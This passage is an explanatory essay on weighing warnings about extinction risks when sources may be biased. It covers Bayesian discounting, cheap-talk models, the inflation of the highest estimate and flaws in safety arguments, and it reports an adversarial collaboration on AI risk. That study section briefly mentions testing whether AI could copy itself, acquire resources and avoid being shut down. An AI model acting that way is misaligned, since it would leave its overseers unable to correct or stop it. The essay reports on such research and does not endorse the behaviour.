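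Distrust of the weapons scientists would have led to the right conclusion in one case, Wood's claim about four-metre asteroids, which was badly wrong. But the same distrust would have led people to dismiss the whole asteroid hazard, as some did. The absence of the deaths that Wood's claim implied was a much better reason for doubt, because it was evidence against that claim but not against the danger from larger asteroids.

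We can't infer from these two cases how often motives are a good guide. The cases are famous partly because the accusations were so bitter and partly because scientists could investigate the physics, and neither feature is typical of arguments about extinction. Even if the cases were a random sample, and motives had pointed to the wrong side in both, that would be only weak evidence that motives are a poor guide. If motives pointed to the right side 78% of the time, they would still point to the wrong side in both cases about one time in 20.

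## How far a suspected bias should change a belief

The genetic fallacy is treating the origin of a belief as proof that the belief is false. Sagan wanted disarmament and Teller wanted bigger bombs, but neither wish affects how high smoke rises above a burning city. Knowing why someone believes in a danger tells us about that person, so we still need separate evidence about the danger.

Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. Martin's objection to the overkill calculation requires no trust, because any reader can see that a bomb cannot kill more people than live near it. But most readers could not check what he wrote about the ozone layer, so they had to rely on his competence and honesty. Anyone who thought he was bending the facts to suit a political strategy had a reason to be less sure of those claims, and how much less sure depends on how likely he was to say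 the same thing if it were false.

### What a warning is worth

Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that some new technology carries a high risk of extinction. She can't judge the technology herself, so she listens to a research institute, a campaign group, a preacher who sees doom everywhere, and a ministry that is promoting the technology. The table gives invented figures for how often each would issue a warning, and what she should then believe:

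| Source | Warns if the risk is high | Warns if the risk is low | Her belief after a warning | Her belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Campaign group | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Preacher | 100% | 100% | 10% | (he always warns) |
| Ministry | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6.4% |

The 47% can be derived by imagining 100 technologies like this one, 10 of them high-risk. The institute warns about 8 of those 10 and about 9 of the other 90, so 8 of its 17 warnings (47%) are correct. The campaign group warns about 9 of the 10 but also about 54 of the 90, so only 9 of its 63 warnings are correct. The group's warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it is as strong a piece of evidence as one red chip in the two-bag experiment.

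The preacher always predicts doom, so his warning leaves her belief at 10%. It could lower her estimate only if he warned more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. People who notice that a speaker always predicts doom often make the mistake of talking as if that made doom less likely.

The campaign group's silence is almost as reassuring as the institute's, because a group so quick to sound the alarm would probably have done so if there were anything to find. The ministry, by contrast, has an interest in the technology, so its reassurances are weak evidence, and its warnings are strong evidence because they go against that interest.

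In practice she may not know which kind of source she is dealing with. If she thinks an unfamiliar group is equally likely to resemble the institute or the campaign group, its warning should raise her estimate of the danger from 10% to 21%. It should also raise her suspicion that the group is alarmist from 50% to 79%, because alarmists issue most of the warnings.

Several weak warnings can add up to a strong one, but only if the groups giving them reached their conclusions independently. In that case, it would take just over five warnings from groups like the campaign group to equal one from the institute. If four of five groups are repeating what the fifth said, their warnings count as one.

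A warning she has heavily discounted may still be worth acting on. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the higher the stakes, the less it should take for us to heed a warning. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA of the danger without large statistical trials to support them. One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. A partial answer is that someone who, like the preacher, would predict disaster whatever the facts gives us no reason to change our estimate, however big the disaster. The paper's answer is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but that won't satisfy a critic who thinks those claims are inflated. Yudkowsky, who takes extinction risks very seriously, adds a practical problem. If merely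 suggesting a danger were enough to stop a project, scientists would stop making such suggestions.

### Why exact warnings are hard to believe

The sources in the table could only warn or stay silent, but real experts can also say how bad a danger is. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens when an expert knows the truth but wants a different response from the one the listener would choose. In the standard example, the severity of a danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to respond in proportion to the severity. The expert wants a response higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Both know this, but the listener can't check what the expert says, and the expert can say anything without penalty.

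Exact figures are useless to the listener in this situation. If the bias is 0.05, an expert who finds a severity of 0.40 wants a response of 0.45, and would report 0.45 to a listener who believed it. The listener would learn to subtract 0.05, the expert would add another 0.05 to compensate, and so on.

Vague statements can still be credible. With a bias of 0.05, the expert can credibly use up to three messages, such as "low", "medium" and "high". These cover ranges 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide on the scale, and the listener responds to each with the middle of its range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An expert who finds a severity of 0.47, on the border between "medium" and "high", wants a response of 0.52. That is halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so she is indifferent between the two words. If her finding were lower she would prefer "medium" or "low", and if it were higher she would prefer "high".

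Alarms are therefore vaguest at the top of the scale, where "high" covers everything from just under a half to the maximum. The listener can't insist on a stricter meaning. If she took "high" to mean at least 0.70, an expert who had found 0.65 would also say "high", and the word would no longer mean that.

Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer messages:

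| Bias | Most messages the expert can credibly use | Width of the lowest range | Width of the highest range | Reduction in the listener's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

A modest bias thus means the listener learns less detail, but she is still much better informed than if she had ignored the expert. If the bias is 0.25 or more, nothing the expert says is informative. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that the expert can convey more when the two parties' preferences are closer.

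Listeners in this model don't end up too worried on average, because they know about the bias and allow for it. Campaigners who exaggerate will inflate the beliefs only of people who don't realise they are doing so. The model also applies in reverse, to a company that wants a weaker response than the public does. The company's reassurances are then the vaguest messages, and with a bias of 0.05, "safe" could mean anything from 0 to 0.53.

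A biased expert may not know the details she seems to be hiding. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) points out that someone who would withhold information has little reason to collect it, since she can get the same result with less effort by studying the problem in less depth. A campaign that will say "high" whether the severity is 0.5 or 0.9 has no use for research that distinguishes between them. Outsiders can look for this by asking whether an organisation has ever paid for a study that might have embarrassed it.

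Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, found that consulting more than one expert helps most when their biases are small and point in opposite directions, although even then the listener won't learn everything they know. This supports hearing from both a mild optimist and a mild pessimist about a technology, but not staging a debate between the most extreme people on each side.

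In real disputes about extinction, people often don't know how biased an expert is, or even in which direction. Critics accuse the same AI companies of exaggerating the danger and of hiding it. The model also assumes that nobody can check the expert's claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with earlier ones by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which people can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Listeners can then treat missing evidence as a bad sign, so the expert has a reason to publish. A calculation that rivals can repeat is closer to this kind of evidence, so it is usually better to ask an expert for her calculation than to guess how much to discount her conclusion.

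### The highest of ten honest estimates

The public can get an exaggerated idea of a risk even if every expert is honest and unbiased. Suppose that ten dangers are equally likely to cause extinction, and that researchers' estimates of each are as likely to be too high as too low. The errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest of the ten estimates will be too high by about 1.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of roughly 35. Journalists who report only that estimate will mislead their readers, even if they report it accurately.

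The same is true if ten researchers study one danger and the most worried of them writes a book about it. With 100 researchers, the highest estimate would be roughly 300 times too high, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

The lowest estimate is wrong by just as much in the other direction. The highest and lowest of ten honest estimates of the same risk will therefore typically differ by a factor of about 1,000. Ordinary error is enough to explain such a gap between an alarmist and a sceptic, though many people would assume the explanation must be psychological.

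A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that rational bidders allow for this by bidding less. Readers can make a similar correction. If the probabilities of different dangers vary about as much as the estimates err, the best guess lies halfway, in orders of magnitude, between the estimate and the typical probability. For example, if a typical danger has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and someone estimates this one at 1 in 1,000, the best guess is 1 in 10,000. However, the typical probability is hard to know. Correcting too strongly would be a mistake, because the danger with the highest estimate may really be the worst one.

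### When the safety argument is wrong

Very low estimates have a different weakness, which came up in the dispute over Halstead's figure for climate change. They hold only if the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that readers should also allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

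P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, an expert puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Her argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is therefore one in a million, which makes the total risk about 1,000 times the expert's figure. A lower estimate from the expert would hardly change this total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. With the same chances of a flaw and of disaster after a flaw, a reader should still put the risk at about one in a million.

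A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are especially likely to contain a mistake. One of the papers on the safety of the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was at most 2 in a billion a year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit.

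The flaw can be in the underlying theory, in how someone applies it, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

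A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is flawed. For example, the central proof in Crawford and Sobel's paper contained mistakes that apparently went uncorrected for almost 40 years. In 2021, Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* corrected the proof and confirmed that the theorem was true.

People can also disagree about whether something is a flaw. Ord and colleagues say that Brookhaven's collider ran for five years on a faulty safety argument, because it did not correct for the anthropic shadow. Philosophers who reject the anthropic shadow would say that no correction was needed. The researchers who made the correction still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

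The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. That estimate has to rest on what we would believe without the argument. This is why the formula gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil. Any argument that dropping it is safe might be flawed, but nobody has a reason to think that dropping it is more dangerous than holding on to it. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculated that even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the risk would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15%. They thought assuming so low a figure without a substantive argument was overly bold. Many physicists would think 0.15% far too high, but repeating the original safety calculation won't settle that disagreement.

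Several independent arguments that a risk is low help more than a single argument that gives a lower probability, because all of them would have to fail. Defenders of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach when they argued that it would not create dangerous black holes. They added evidence from dense stars to the theory that black holes evaporate.

A reader who suspects bias can also use the formula, by raising the chance that an argument is flawed, because people who want a particular answer are more likely to overlook mistakes that lead to it. If she thinks that an institution's interests make a flaw in its safety argument ten times as likely, raising the chance to 1 in 100, her estimate in the example rises from one in a million to 1 in 100,000. Suspicion has a smaller proportional effect in a second example, where a campaigner argues for a 20% risk and the reader would believe in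 a 1% risk without the argument. If she first gives the argument a 20% chance of being flawed, her estimate is about 16%. If she then comes to suspect the campaigner and raises that chance to 50%, her estimate falls by about a third, to 10.5%.

The chance that an argument is flawed weakens claims that extinction is nearly certain, just as it weakens claims that extinction is nearly impossible. If an argument for a 99% risk has a 20% chance of being flawed, a reader who would otherwise put the risk at 1% should end up at about 79%.

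Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. But a reader who is 90% confident that safety calculations can be taken at face value should still raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Explaining a belief instead of answering it

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis complained that people had started diagnosing their opponents instead of answering their arguments. He named this habit "Bulverism", after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says that you have to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". His example is someone who believes he has a lot of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to add up the man's accounts rather than study his psychology. It makes sense to ask what led him astray only if the sum is wrong.

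In a passage from the essay, quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says that all beliefs have causes, but that some of these causes are reasons. A Bulverist assumes that only his own side has reasons. Someone makes this assumption if they think that pessimists are seeking attention while optimists have simply looked at the data.

Lewis's advice works best for questions that people can settle for themselves, such as how much money is in a bank account. Hardly anyone can calculate how much soot would reach the stratosphere after a nuclear war, so most people have to decide whom to trust, and they may reasonably consider motives when they do. Addressing the facts before explaining why someone is wrong, as Lewis recommended, also doesn't guarantee a fair result. Martin first argued that nuclear war would leave billions of survivors,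 then explained why people thought otherwise. Pittock replied to the physics before he accused Martin of denial. Each was still wrong about some of the facts, and explaining why others disagreed may have made his own errors harder for him to notice.

Yudkowsky ends his list of biases by warning that "every true idea which discomforts you" will seem to match at least one psychological error. This warning is convenient for him, because he expects other people to find his ideas uncomfortable. It applies equally to false ideas, but that supports his point. If nearly every frightening claim matches some bias, whether or not the claim is true, then finding a match should not change our belief.

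He thinks that accusations of cognitive bias are harder to misuse than psychoanalysis. Accusing someone of the conjunction fallacy leads naturally to listing the details that make their story improbable, which other people can then dispute, whereas accusing someone of being unable to face death offers no such details. Most of Martin's twelve reasons are of this less useful kind, but his complaint that Schell had treated worst cases as settled is specific enough to dispute.

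### Making opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design and carry out a study together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tried a version of this after the forecasting tournament had failed to bring the views of specialists and superforecasters closer together. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants.

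For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read about the subject, made forecasts and argued with one another online and by video. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which meant either extinction or an extreme collapse lasting at least a million years. The median answers were:

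| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Extinction or other very severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year by which AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap for 2100 shrank a little, but not necessarily because of the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

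The project found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not just a misunderstanding. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the two groups gave similar estimates for the next 1,000 years. They also started from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group thought of the large animals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived.

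People who start with different beliefs can continue to disagree even if nobody is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people can't continue to disagree once they know one another's probabilities. But the theorem assumes that they had the same beliefs before they saw any evidence, and these groups almost certainly did not.

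The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer, on average, to narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement.

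Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could mean that people follow their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that participants would assume people they trusted had changed their minds because of important new evidence, but they had not yet distinguished between the two explanations.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that the worried group was more likely to be biased because, if its members are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters could raise their estimates without losing much. One could just as easily say that superforecasters owe their reputations to assuming that the future will resemble the past, and would hate to find that this fails on the most important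 question of all. The reader also argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried group's argument had failed to persuade people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. This is a better argument because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. How much weight it deserves depends on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to such questions, which nobody yet knows.

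Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have also produced few conversions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 of them. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured the other side. Some should have said so if about half of the results had favoured each side and scholars had reported them accurately. Motivated reasoning may explain this, but scholars who did badly may also have ignored the survey, and many of the results were mixed. One scholar who had been a neutral arbiter said both sides had perhaps been exaggerating beforehand.

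Nearly all of the scholars said they would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. But everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey left out the worst failures. Tetlock and Clark were open about the limits of their sample, but they have promoted the method for years, and Tetlock also helped write the study of AI risk, so they have a stake in the method's reputation.

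Opponents may also agree on a test that matters little to either of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that researchers who look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can end up testing side issues. The questions about AI in 2030 may have had the same weakness. The method seems better at finding out what people disagree about than at ending the disagreement.

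### Judging arguments without the names

An easier remedy is to judge an argument without knowing who made it. In earlier experiments, conversations with an AI system that offered facts tailored to each person's beliefs substantially weakened belief in conspiracy theories, although people often assume that those who hold such beliefs believe what they want to and will ignore any evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that this also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so much of the effect probably came from the facts themselves. Anyone who decides that an opponent's belief is purely emotional may therefore fail to offer evidence that would have changed the opponent's mind.

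The supposed source may still have some influence. In the debates that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes, people who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view than people who believed it was human. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 83%, and the cause is unclear, because people may have decided their opponent was an AI only after being persuaded. Neither study was about extinction.

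Hiding authors' names also removes useful information, because a reader who can't check a claim needs to know how reliable its source is. One solution is to read the argument without the author's name, note which steps one has to take on trust, and then find out who wrote it. Suspicion of the author should affect only those steps.

None of this helps someone who looks for mistakes on only one side. Suppose each side in a dispute has ten arguments, four of which are flawed. A partisan finds 90% of the flaws in the other side's arguments but only 30% of the flaws in her own side's. On average, 8.8 of her side's arguments will seem sound to her, compared with 6.4 of the other side's, although the two sides are equally strong. Every criticism she makes is correct, but getting better at finding her opponents' mistakes would make her more confident in her side without making her more accurate.

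Yudkowsky describes a study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read a balanced set of arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking arguments they disagreed with, and their views moved further apart. Those who knew more about politics were more prone to this because they could think of more objections. Yudkowsky warns that learning a list of biases can have the same effect by giving people more things to accuse their opponents of.

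Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the work between two teams that repeatedly criticise each other. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, and a red team tries to show that the danger is real. That suits a collider, because its builders are likely to want it to be safe. For a campaign group's report, the red team should instead try to show that the danger is small.

In an experiment by Celniker and Ditto, some participants rated a study's methods without knowing its results. A reader can similarly examine how researchers reached an estimate, and decide whether the method is good enough to change her mind, before looking at the estimate. This is harder with arguments about extinction than with most research, because the title usually reveals the conclusion.
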